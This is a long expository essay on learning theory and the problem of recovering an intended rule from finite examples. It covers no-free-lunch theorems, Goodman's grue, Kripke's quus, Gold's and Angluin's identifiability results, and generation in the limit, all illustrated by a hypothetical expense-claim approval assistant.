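# Inferring intended functions from finite examples of behaviour and the limits of learnability

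## What it means to recover an intended rule from examples

People often teach by showing cases instead of stating a rule. An accountant hands a trainee last year's files, or a company trains a program on records of good decisions. The learner sees a finite number of examples and has to form a rule that also covers cases it hasn't seen. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, which David Hume gave its classic form in the eighteenth century. Computer scientists have studied mathematical versions of it since the 1960s and have proved a good deal about when a learner can succeed.

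A teacher who has a particular rule in mind wants the learner to end up with that rule and no other, which is a more specific goal than doing well on new cases.

### An assistant that approves expense claims

Suppose a firm wants a software assistant to approve or reject expense claims. Instead of a written policy, the finance manager gives it a file of past claims with her decisions, and the assistant has to infer the policy from them. Each claim has 20 yes/no features, such as whether it has a receipt, whether the amount is within budget, whether the employee filed on time, and whether a director signed. The manager approves a claim if it has a receipt and is within budget. The other 18 features don't affect her decisions.

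That policy is the *intended rule*, the function from inputs to outputs that the person giving the examples has in mind. Each input here is a claim, a full set of 20 answers, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible claims. A rule assigns one decision to each claim, and two policies with different wording are the same rule if they make the same decision on every claim.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers. It could contain every possible column, which would make the number of rules 315,653 digits long. Or it could contain only checklists, which are policies where each feature must be "yes", must be "no", or does not matter. There are 3²⁰ checklists, about 3.5 billion, and the intended rule is among them.

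The *version space* is the set of rules in the class that agree with every example so far. If every approved claim in the file also happened to be filed on time, the version space includes "receipt attached, within budget and filed on time" as well as the intended rule. More examples can shrink the version space but never enlarge it.

Tom Mitchell defined *inductive bias* in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, and Gordon and DesJardins start from this definition. Considering only checklists is a bias, and so is preferring the shorter of two checklists. A learner needs some bias to draw any conclusion about a new claim, so the word does not imply a defect here as it does in ordinary speech.

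### Counting the rules that fit

With the features reduced to four yes-or-no ones (receipt, budget, on time, director's signature), there are 16 possible claims. A rule can approve or reject each claim, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The manager labels ten distinct claims and makes no mistakes. Each label fixes the decision on one claim and halves the number of rules that still fit. Six claims remain unlabelled, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules.

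Of the 64 rules, 32 approve any given claim she has not labelled and 32 reject it, because every way of deciding the other five unlabelled claims can go with either answer.

The examples eliminated more than 65,000 rules, but they settled only the ten claims the manager had already decided. Fifteen labels would leave two rules, which give different answers for the one remaining claim. With all 20 features, a million distinct labelled claims would leave 48,576 unlabelled, and the surviving rules would split evenly on each of them.

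*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. The proof only requires counting these functions.

A learner that considers only checklists can identify the intended rule from four examples. Suppose the manager approves two claims that both have a receipt and are within budget, but have opposite answers on every other feature. A checklist that approves both can require at most a receipt and a sum within budget, so four checklists remain: require both, only the receipt, only the budget, or nothing. She then rejects a claim that is within budget but has no receipt, and another that has a receipt but is over budget, which leaves only the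 intended rule. Four such examples are also enough with 20 features, where they single out one rule from 3.5 billion. The same examples settle only four of more than a million lines for the learner with the unrestricted class.

All of that gain came from the choice of class, which can be wrong. Suppose the real policy was "receipt attached and within budget, or signed by a director", and neither rejected claim had a director's signature. All four decisions fit that policy too. The assistant would still find exactly one checklist that fits the examples, but it would be the wrong rule, and nothing in the four examples would reveal the error.

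### The no-free-lunch result

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into theorems about learning algorithms, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For yes/no predictions, if every possible rule is given equal weight, every algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Guessing that the pattern will continue therefore does no better, across the eight histories, than guessing that it will break.

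On Wolpert's interpretation, all algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this, and their objection looks right. Weighting every history equally amounts to assuming that the next answer is a fair coin toss however many answers came before, so this seemingly neutral choice makes learning impossible from the start. Wolpert held that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified the equal weighting.

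A weaker statement needs no weighting. For any algorithm that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well, so there is no universal learner. This rules out learning without assumptions, but not learning with them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and that the guarantees for these methods are relative to the class. "If the policy is a checklist, these four examples identify it" is a guarantee of that sort, and no theorem about averages over all rules contradicts it.

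Whether the assumptions hold then depends on what the world is like. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Limitations*, argue that learning would be impossible in a random world, and that since people do learn, the world cannot be random. Random labels can't be compressed much, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and data tables, and on most of these they got well below the size that random labels would need. They also found that language models, even with random weights, favour simple number sequences over complicated ones. Common learners thus seem to favour the kind of simplicity found in common data, which helps explain why machine learning works. This preference is less useful for recovering one particular intended rule, because "receipt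 and budget" and "receipt, budget and on time" are both simple, and a general preference for simplicity may be too coarse to separate them reliably.

The assistant could get only part of its bias from experience, such as the files of a thousand other firms. Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning which bias to use is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Even if earlier problems revealed their rules completely, every possible rule for the next problem would still fit what came before, so the assistant needs some preference among rules before it sees any data.

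Their worked example shows how hard that preference is to defend. The example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and a function that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked where the function sends 0, most people guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits all three points, because the added product is 0 at each of them, and it sends 0 to 9. Learning theory recommends a small hypothesis class, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Yet each of these functions belongs to a tidy class of exactly 361 members, so the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other.

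### Grue and quus

Two philosophical puzzles make the same point without the counting. In 1955 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second implies that the first emerald examined after the date will be blue. The expense-claim equivalent is a policy of "receipt attached and within budget" until 31 December and "approve everything" afterwards, which matches every decision in the manager's file if the file ends in December.

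Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. This was Goodman's reply to the objection that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a date, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Suppose "bleen" means blue before the date and green after. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Poole and Mackworth make the same point without dates. They replace three yes/no features with three others that carry the same information, and a rule that was complicated in the old features becomes a single feature in the new ones, while some simple rules become complicated. The instruction to take the simplest rule is therefore incomplete until somebody fixes the vocabulary. Goodman's solution was to favour words with a long record of use in successful generalisations, which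 describes how people choose but does not show that they choose correctly.

Saul Kripke's 1982 version concerns addition. Suppose someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both functions. Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman, because he grants complete knowledge of her behaviour and her mind and still asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the candidate answers. Her dispositions can't be that fact, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and a new version of quus can differ from addition for those numbers. On Kripke's account, simplicity fails too,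 because it might help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact. Kripke was expounding an argument he found in Wittgenstein and did not endorse it himself, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

Learning theory mostly assumes that there is a definite intended rule for the learner to find. That is an idealisation for the finance manager, who has surely never considered most of the million possible claims and may have no settled view about some of them.

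Goodman's puzzle, at least, no longer arises once the class of rules is narrow enough. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves one theorem about when the puzzle persists and another about when it does not. The first concerns a learner whose decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a date, a position or a count. However large the training inputs are, there is another learner that behaves identically on all of them but differently on some longer input. The second concerns a learner that can respond only to whether two things are the same, and that has a limited stock of internal states and records. It can meet only finitely many distinct situations, so finite experience fixes its rule for inputs of every size its memory can hold. For example, one such procedure for reversing a string of symbols has eight possible situations,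 all of which occur in strings of length two. Like the checklist, this works by excluding the grue-like rules in advance rather than by refuting them with examples.

### Four things to fix before stating a limit

We can't say whether the assistant can recover the intended rule until we specify a class of rules, as the checklists showed, and three other things.

How well the assistant can recover the rule depends heavily on the kind of evidence it gets. A file of approved and rejected claims is *labelled data*. If the firm keeps only the claims it paid, the assistant has *positive-only data*, and the rule "approve everything" fits every file it could receive. It also matters whether the claims arrive at random or the manager picks them to be instructive, and whether her decisions contain errors.

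The firm could require the exact rule, meaning the right decision on all 1,048,576 claims. It could instead require low error, say one mistake in a hundred on the sort of claims it usually receives, but an assistant could meet that standard and still get every claim of some rare type wrong. Or it could require only acceptable behaviour, meaning that the assistant never approves a claim the manager would reject and passes the doubtful ones to her.

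Finally, what counts as recovering a rule depends on how much time and data the learner is allowed. In identification in the limit, the learner may change its guess finitely many times before settling permanently on a correct one, and there is no deadline. In PAC learning, it must achieve low error, with high probability, from a limited number of examples. Computing time is a separate constraint. A computer can go through 3.5 billion checklists one by one, but will never get through a list whose length has 315,653 digits.

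### Recovering what someone does and recovering why

Suppose the assistant meets the strictest standard and agrees with the manager on every possible claim. It may still not know why she makes those decisions. She might insist on receipts because the tax authority requires them, or because she wants to catch invented purchases. Both purposes lead to the same decisions, so the assistant cannot tell which one she has, even from a complete record. The purposes lead to different decisions when something outside the 20 features changes. If the tax authority dropped its requirement, a manager who cared about tax would stop asking for receipts, while one who cared about fraud would continue.

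The manager can also depart from her own policy, for example by mistakenly approving an over-budget claim late on a Friday. An assistant should copy this mistake if it aims to reproduce her behaviour, but discard it if it aims to recover the intended rule. Philosophers use a similar distinction to criticise attempts to explain meaning by dispositions, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concern what people would do and not what they ought to do. To tell a mistake from a policy, the assistant must assume something about how the manager's purposes lead to her decisions. Researchers who try to infer such purposes usually write them as a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent is trying to achieve.

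A trained model can likewise predict well without having learned the principle behind what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes its template from the history of astronomy, in which Kepler could predict where the planets would be and Newton later found laws that explained the orbits and applied to much else. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different slices of the data. This was one network trained on a narrow range of simulated data, so it is poor evidence about what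 larger models learn, but it shows that a model can predict orbits accurately without using anything like Newton's law.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found a gap between giving correct answers and following a rule, even when they supplied the rule. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, an explicit digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Newer models would probably score higher, but the paper's argument does not depend on the scores. It argues that correct answers on a finite test are compatible with more than one way of producing them, and that those ways can give different answers on inputs outside the test.

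## Deciding whether exact recovery is possible at all

A firm that wants its assistant to get every possible claim right should first ask whether any learner could do so, even with unlimited time and unlimited error-free examples. For some classes of rules, no learner can, and more data of the same kind will not help.

### Gold's model

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning from examples, partly to understand how children learn to speak. He treated a language as a set of strings, and learning it as working out which set it is. The model also covers sets of other things, such as numbers or approved claims.

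*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes how a learner can identify a set from examples of its members. The target is one set from a fixed class, and the learner is given the class but not the target. It receives members of the target one at a time, without end, and after each one it guesses which set is the target. The members can come in any order and can repeat, but each must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it names the target and never changes its answer again. It identifies the target if it succeeds on every such presentation, and it identifies the class if it identifies every set in the class.

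Suppose the target is the set of positive multiples of an unknown whole number k, and the learner always guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After seeing 12, it guesses that k is 12. When 18 arrives, the guess changes to 6, and 30 leaves it there. If 8 appears later, the guess drops to 2. Each new guess is a smaller divisor of the previous one, so a learner that starts at 12 can change its guess at most three times. Since k is one of its own multiples, it must appear at some point, and from then on the guess is k.

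Under Gold's criterion, the learner is eventually right for good, but it gets no signal when that happens. A guess of 6 may be right, but the learner could see a million more multiples of 6 before an 8 shows that the guess was wrong. In this example only a guess of 1 is certain, because 1 has no smaller divisor. In general, as Lange and colleagues note, no procedure can decide whether a learner's current guess is its last.

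Exact recovery is difficult because one learner must identify every target in a class. Any single target is easy, since a learner that answers "multiples of 6" whatever it sees will identify the multiples of 6.

The multiples example uses positive-only data, which Gold called "text". He also studied labelled data, which he called "informant". In his model, every possible item eventually appears with its label.

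### Why positive-only data can fail

Suppose the firm has an unlimited number of potential suppliers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The manager either pays only the suppliers on some finite list or pays every supplier. The assistant sees only the claims she paid.

If the finite lists were the only possibilities, the assistant could guess the list of suppliers it has seen so far. Every supplier on her list would eventually appear, and the guess would then stop changing. But once the class also includes the rule "pay every supplier", no learner can identify every rule in the class.

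The proof starts with any learner that identifies every finite list. We show it supplier 1 repeatedly. An endless run of 1s is a proper presentation of the list {1}, so the learner must eventually guess {1}. When it does, we switch to supplier 2 and repeat that until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must do for the same reason. We then switch to supplier 3, and so on. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so every supplier eventually appears, and the whole sequence is a proper presentation of "pay every supplier". The learner changes its guess infinitely often on this sequence, so it fails to identify this infinite rule.

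The argument works for any infinite set, which gives Gold's theorem that no learner can identify, from positive-only data, a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. This rules out learning the class of regular languages from such data. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The theorem also rules out the larger class of context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

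Johnson (2004) gives a more general version in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. It needs only an endless chain of sets, each containing the one before, plus the set of everything in the chain. Spending limits have this form, because the rules "pay claims up to £1", "pay claims up to £2" and so on are nested, and together they cover everything that "no limit" allows. An assistant that guesses the highest amount paid so far will find any limit but will never settle if there is none. An assistant that does settle on "no limit" will be wrong if the true limit is higher than anything it has seen.

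Johnson wrote partly to correct misreadings of the theorem. Some authors had blamed the complexity of grammar, but a class of very complex sets is easy to learn if no two of them share a member, because a single example picks out the right one. Others had assumed that the theorem applies only to learners without biases, but the proof works against any learner, whatever its biases or memory. This includes a learner that treats missing examples as negative evidence, dropping a broad rule for a narrower one if 1,000 examples go by without anything that only the broad rule allows. It can still fail because the missing items can turn up after the thousandth example. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed a similar strategy for children.

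Exact recovery becomes possible if the examples are labelled, so that the assistant also sees rejected claims. It can then guess "every supplier" until the first rejection, and after that guess the list of suppliers approved so far.

### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of sets a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Every set S in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite subset of S that no proper subset of S in the class contains.

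The single number k is a tell-tale for the multiples of k. Any set of multiples that contains k consists of the multiples of some divisor of k, so it contains all the multiples of k and cannot be a proper subset of them. "Pay every supplier" has no tell-tale if all the finite lists are in the class, because any finite group of suppliers is one of those lists.

The tell-tale condition is necessary. Suppose a learner identifies a set L. Then there is a finite sequence of members of L after which no further members of L will change its guess. Otherwise, any such sequence could be extended with members of L that change the guess. Adding the remaining members of L one at a time between these extensions would produce a presentation of L on which the learner never settles. Let T be the set of items in the sequence after which the guess stays fixed. If a proper subset of L in the class also contained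 T, its presentation could begin with the same sequence. All later items would belong to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and fail to identify the subset. Therefore no such subset exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

The tell-tale condition is also sufficient, at least for a learner with no limits on what it can compute. The learner uses a fixed list of the sets and guesses the first one that contains everything seen so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. A wrong set that comes before the target in the list either lacks some member of the target or contains the whole target and more. In the first case, the missing member eventually appears and rules the set out. In the second, the set's tell-tale can't lie entirely inside the target, because the target is a smaller set in the class. Part of the tell-tale therefore never appears, and the learner never guesses that set. Only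 finitely many sets come before the target, so the learner eventually guesses the target and never changes its guess.

Every finite class meets the condition. A tell-tale for L can be built by picking, for each smaller set in the class, one member of L that the set lacks. The checklists for expense claims are a finite class, and their tell-tales can be very small. The manager's two approved claims, which left four checklists possible, are a tell-tale for the intended rule because that rule is the narrowest of the four. An assistant that always guesses the narrowest checklist that fits can therefore recover the rule from those two claims, without seeing the two rejected ones.

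According to Lange and colleagues, a learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure that, given any set's place in the list, prints the members of that set's tell-tale one by one. The procedure doesn't have to indicate when it has finished. The learner uses the members printed so far, and may have to withdraw a guess when another appears. If tell-tales exist but no program can print them, a learner can still reach a point after which all its guesses are correct, but it may keep switching forever between different descriptions of the same set.

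If the procedure does signal the end of each tell-tale, the learner can be more cautious, changing its guess only when an example contradicts it and never guessing a set larger than the target. But Lange and Zeugmann proved that a computable learner can identify some classes only if it sometimes guesses too broadly. An assistant that acted on such guesses would pay claims the manager would reject, and no paid claim in its file could show the mistake.

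Tell-tales can be hard to find directly, but Angluin also found a simpler test. A learner can identify a class if each item belongs to only finitely many of its sets. In the class of sets of multiples, for example, 12 belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. A class that passes this test remains identifiable when combinations of its sets are added, provided that there is a fixed cap on how many sets each combination can include. In the supplier example, each supplier belongs to just two of the basic rules, "pay only supplier n" and "pay every supplier". If combinations are capped at 50 sets, the assistant can guess that the rule covers only the suppliers seen so far, then switch to "pay every supplier" when a 51st appears. Without the cap, the class is the one that Gold's theorem shows cannot be identified.

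A small change to the definition of a class can determine whether it is identifiable. Angluin studied text patterns built only by joining and repeating pieces. If every repeated piece must occur at least once, any string fits only finitely many patterns, so the class is identifiable. If a repeated piece may be absent, the string "ab" fits "ab followed by any number of copies of v" for every possible v, and the class is not identifiable when the alphabet has two or more letters.

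### Labelled data and identification by enumeration

For labelled data, Gold used *identification by enumeration*. The learner puts the rules in a list and always guesses the first one that agrees with every example so far. Each wrong rule before the intended one gives the wrong answer on some item, and the learner rules it out for good when that item eventually arrives with its label. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the intended one, so the learner reaches it and keeps it, because no example ever contradicts it. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that this method works for any class whose rules can be put in a list. How the rules overlap doesn't matter, so the method also works for spending limits and supplier lists.

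A learner that works through the list in order can make one wrong guess for every wrong rule near the top. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a faster method for yes/no rules, by Barzdin and Freivalds. The learner predicts each answer by majority vote among the rules that still fit, so every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. With 3.5 billion checklists, it can make at most 31 wrong predictions. For an endless list, the learner takes the rules in blocks, and the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the intended rule's position.

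All this assumes that a computer can go through the list and work out each rule's output on any input. That assumption fails for the *total computable functions*, which are the rules that some program can compute on every input. Gold proved that no computable learner can identify all of them from input-output pairs. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) starts from this result.

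No program can list exactly the computable functions from whole numbers to whole numbers that always give an answer. Suppose one could, and call the listed functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Define g(x) as fₓ(x) + 1. Then g is also computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each fₙ at input n, so it is missing from the list.

That defeats enumeration, but a cleverer learner might not need a list. A second construction, much like the one with the suppliers, rules out every computable learner:

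1. Give the learner the outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to some point. The function could continue with 0s for ever or with 1s for ever. Both versions are computable, so the learner must be able to identify both.
2. The learner's current guess can't be right for both versions. If the outputs carry on with 0s, or if they carry on with 1s, it must eventually change its guess.
3. Simulate the learner on longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until one of them produces a change. Add that run to the function and return to the first step.

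Each value of the resulting function comes from a search that always ends, so the function is computable and total. The learner changes its guess about this function infinitely often, so it never identifies it.

The third step works only because the learner is a program that another program can simulate. A learner that didn't have to be a program could use a complete list of the functions, which exists even though no program can produce it, and would succeed by enumeration. In the case of the suppliers, even such a learner fails, because the examples don't contain enough information.

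Zeugmann and Zilles describe a learner that has found a program matching all the examples so far. When a new example arrives, the learner runs the program on the new input, but the program keeps running. It may be about to give the right answer or it may never stop, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which. The learner therefore risks waiting forever or abandoning the right program.

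A limit on running time removes this problem, even if the limit varies from rule to rule. The learner can run each candidate for its allowed number of steps and discard it if it hasn't answered. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify all functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This can be shown by listing every pairing of a program with a polynomial limit, and treating each pair as the rule "run this program for this many steps, and answer 0 if it hasn't finished". Every rule in the list gives an answer, and every polynomial-time function appears somewhere, so enumeration works again. They also show that the class of functions needs no restriction if each example comes with a rough upper bound on how long the computation took.

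A policy that a finance manager applies surely runs within some modest computational limit, so with labelled data, computability rarely prevents exact recovery in practice. The size of the class is a much more serious obstacle, because a learner may need far more time or examples than anyone has.

### Allowing several guesses

Angluin's condition is strict. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) study a learner that may name up to k sets at each step and succeeds if, from some point on, the target is always among them.

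The main example uses the set of all integers, together with every set that leaves out exactly one integer. A learner that makes one guess at a time can't learn this family from positive-only data, because "all integers" has no tell-tale. Any finite group of integers also fits inside a set that leaves out some other integer. Johnson's version of Gold's theorem doesn't cover this case, since the family contains no rising chain. Two guesses at a time are enough. The learner always names "all integers" and also "everything except i", where i is the first integer in some fixed order that hasn't appeared yet. If the target leaves out an integer, every integer before it in the order eventually appears, and the second guess settles on the right answer.

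If the class also includes every set that leaves out two integers, two guesses are no longer enough. Charikar and colleagues prove that k guesses are enough exactly when the class splits into k smaller classes, each of which a learner could identify with one guess. The enlarged class splits into three, according to how many integers a set leaves out, so three guesses are enough. For some classes, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

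The supplier rules split into the finite lists and the single rule "pay every supplier", so the assistant can succeed with two guesses. The firm gets two policies, one of which is eventually right. More paid claims can't always show which one, because if the manager has a finite list, "pay every supplier" will still be consistent with every claim she pays. Charikar and colleagues contrast this with ordinary yes/no prediction, where extra guesses bring no extra power because a learner can test several candidate rules on further labelled examples and keep the best. If the firm saw the manager reject even one supplier, it could rule out "pay every supplier" and use the list.

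### Learning from pairs

Li and colleagues still allow the learner only one guess but change the evidence it receives. Each observation is a pair of items, exactly one of which belongs to the target, and the learner isn't told which. An auditor would be in this position if she knew that the manager had paid one of two claims but not which one. Every member of the target must appear in at least one pair.

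A rule and its exact opposite produce the same pairs, so no learner can tell them apart. A learner can identify a class from error-free pairs if the class meets Angluin's condition and if any two of its sets, when neither contains the other, share at least one member and together cover every possible item. If two infinite sets had no members in common, a single positive example would settle which is the target, but a stream of pairs with one item from each set would fit both, so the sets must overlap. A learner can therefore identify fewer classes from error-free pairs than from error-free positive examples, even though every pair includes an item from outside the target.

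Errors can reverse this. Suppose each rule accepts everything except one item, and one positive example may be wrong. A presentation that shows every item then fits all these rules, because the excluded item could be the one error. With pairs, every correct pair must include the excluded item. The learner can therefore choose the item missing from the fewest pairs, which works for any finite number of wrong pairs. Li and colleagues show that if the number of errors can grow without limit, however slowly, no two rules remain distinguishable.

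These pairs carry less information than the comparisons people often make, because those comparisons also show which of the two answers is better.

### What Gold's theorem shows about real learners

Cognitive scientists have often used Gold's theorem to argue that children are born with knowledge of what human languages can be like. They reason that children hear mostly correct sentences and don't learn from being told which sentences are wrong. The theorem shows that nobody could identify a language this way without restrictions on the class of possible languages. Since children do learn to speak, these scientists conclude that something innate must supply the restrictions.

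Johnson argues that this mixes up two meanings of "learnable". Gold's sense, which Johnson calls *identifiable*, requires some learner to find exactly the right language from every presentation, with no time limit. The psychologists' sense, which he calls *acquirable*, means roughly that almost any normal child in almost any normal setting will pick up the language, or something close enough to it, by about age five. A class of languages can have either property without the other.

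The lack of a time limit makes a particularly large difference. Suppose the learner must be right by the nth sentence, and the class contains two languages that share some sentences. The first n sentences presented could all belong to both languages. Whichever language the learner then names, the rest of the presentation could come from the other. With a fixed deadline, hardly any interesting class is identifiable in Gold's sense, yet children do learn under something like a deadline. Morgan estimated in 1989 that a child acquires a language after about 4.3 million sentences. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any calculator can do but doesn't affect people's use of calculators in practice.

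This is a convincing objection to the argument about children. It is less clear how far the objection exempts other learners from the theorem, because that depends on how their examples arise. Gold himself showed that positive-only data are enough to identify every set that a program can list, provided that a sufficiently simple program generates the presentation and the learner may answer with a program that lists the target's members. The learner can apply enumeration to the programs that might be producing its examples.

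Random examples help much less. Charikar and colleagues also consider examples drawn independently at random from the target. If the class is identifiable in the limit, a learner can make its chance of a wrong guess fall exponentially as the examples accumulate. If it is not, no learner can guarantee that this chance falls to zero, even slowly. The problem therefore remains even when no malicious teacher chooses the examples, because the learner must cope with every way of drawing them at random, including ways in which the revealing ones are extremely rare. A learner that knows more about how the examples arise may be able to do better.

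Johnson's objection about time also applies to the positive results. A proof that a class is identifiable does not show the firm whether ten thousand claims are enough. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) presents such limitations as part of the reason for PAC learning, which requires low error from a limited number of examples. The requirement of an exact answer can also be relaxed, most directly in generation in the limit, where the learner only has to produce new correct examples.

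### Checking a class of rules

Suppose the assistant now reads the free-text description on each claim. The manager approves a claim unless its description contains a forbidden word, and there is no end to the words that employees might use. These checks show whether exact recovery is possible:

1. *Is the class finite?* If it is, a learner can identify it from either kind of data, and the remaining question is how many examples it needs. If the forbidden words all come from a dictionary of 50,000 entries, the class is finite, though enormous. With no limit on the possible words, it is infinite.

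2. *Do the examples include mistakes marked as mistakes?* With labelled data, it is enough that a program can list the rules and work out what each one says about any claim. A program can list every finite set of forbidden words, so enumeration will find the right one.

3. *With positive-only data, does the broadest rule have a tell-tale?* Here the broadest rule is "nothing is forbidden". However many approved descriptions the assistant has read, some word hasn't appeared in any of them, and a rule that forbids only that word fits just as well. There is no tell-tale, so approved claims alone can't identify the class. A cap doesn't help as it did with the suppliers, because the problem remains even if the manager forbids at most one word.

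4. *Would outside knowledge remove the troublesome rule?* If the firm knows that the manager forbids exactly one word, none of the remaining rules is narrower than another, and the assistant can guess the first word in some fixed order that hasn't appeared yet. If she forbids either one word or none, two guesses are enough.

5. *Is the intended rule in the class?* If the manager forbids "gift" only when the claim is over £50, no list of forbidden words is correct. The identification theorems make no promise about a target outside the class. The assistant may settle on a wrong rule or never settle at all.

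## Deciding whether correct behaviour is enough without the rule

Even when paid claims alone don't determine the manager's rule, the firm may be able to use them. Suppose it only wants new examples of acceptable claims for a staff handbook. The assistant can choose which examples to write, and it never has to decide whether other claims are acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can produce new valid examples in many cases where no learner can find the rule.

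Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting, in which the learner sees members of an unknown target from a known list of sets, but their learner names an item after each example instead of a set. It is never told whether its items are valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, every item it names belongs to the target and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. This is *generation in the limit*, and their learner achieves it for every list of infinite sets. The sets have to be infinite because a finite one eventually runs out of new members, so the theorem doesn't cover the manager's finite supplier lists.

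### A class where generation is easy and identification is impossible

One collection contains the set of all integers and, for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of integers from −n upward. The integers could be days counted from the start of an employee's permanent posting abroad. The manager either pays for purchases made from n days before the posting onward, or pays for them however early they are made.

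Consider the class made up of the set of all integers and every set of the form "from −n upward". No learner can identify every set in this class from positive examples alone, because any finite group of integers also fits inside some set "from −n upward", so "all integers" has no tell-tale. A learner can still generate valid new members by naming the integer one above the largest it has seen. This works from the first example onward, because any set in the class that contains a number also contains every larger number.

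The drawback is that once this learner has seen 0 or any positive number, it never outputs a negative one. A handbook written this way would leave out all purchases made before the posting, such as flights booked in advance, even if the manager pays for them.

### The general algorithm

Naming the next integer works only for classes like this one. For an arbitrary list of sets, enumeration (generating from the first set that fits the examples so far) can fail. If "all integers" comes first, no example ever contradicts it, and the learner may keep naming numbers below the true limit.

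Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner does the following at step t:

1. It takes the first t sets on the list and keeps those that contain every example so far.
2. Among these, it looks for *critical* sets. A set is critical if it lies inside every consistent set that comes before it on the list.
3. It names an unseen member of the last critical set.

This works because only finitely many sets come before the target in the list, and any that lacks a member of the target is ruled out when that member appears. Once these have been ruled out, the earlier sets that remain all contain the whole target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical set later in the list must be a subset of the target, because the target is an earlier consistent set. The last critical set is therefore the target or a subset of it, so all its members are valid, though the learner can never determine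 when it has reached this stage.

Suppose the list of integer sets begins with "all integers", followed by "from 0 upward", "from −1 upward" and so on, and the lowest number shown so far is −3. Once the learner has reached the fifth set, the last critical set is "from −3 upward". Later sets also fit the examples, but each is larger than an earlier set that fits, so none is critical. The learner can name −2 and −1 if they haven't appeared, but it names numbers below −3 only after it sees a lower example.

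A program can't always check whether one infinite set lies inside another, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program only needs to check whether a given item belongs to a given set on the list. It compares the sets on a finite stretch of items, extending the stretch until it finds an item to name. A longer stretch may show that the chosen set isn't critical, and the program then goes back to an earlier set. This can happen at most t − 1 times at step t, so the search always ends.

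For some classes, the learner can never be certain that its guess is valid. Suppose the target is an arithmetic progression that rises forever, plus a finite number of stray numbers. The examples so far could all be strays, so any unseen number might be invalid. The learner can take the two largest numbers shown and add their difference to the larger. After 5, 12, 40 and 50, it names 60. Once the examples include two numbers from the progression that are larger than every stray, its answers are always valid.

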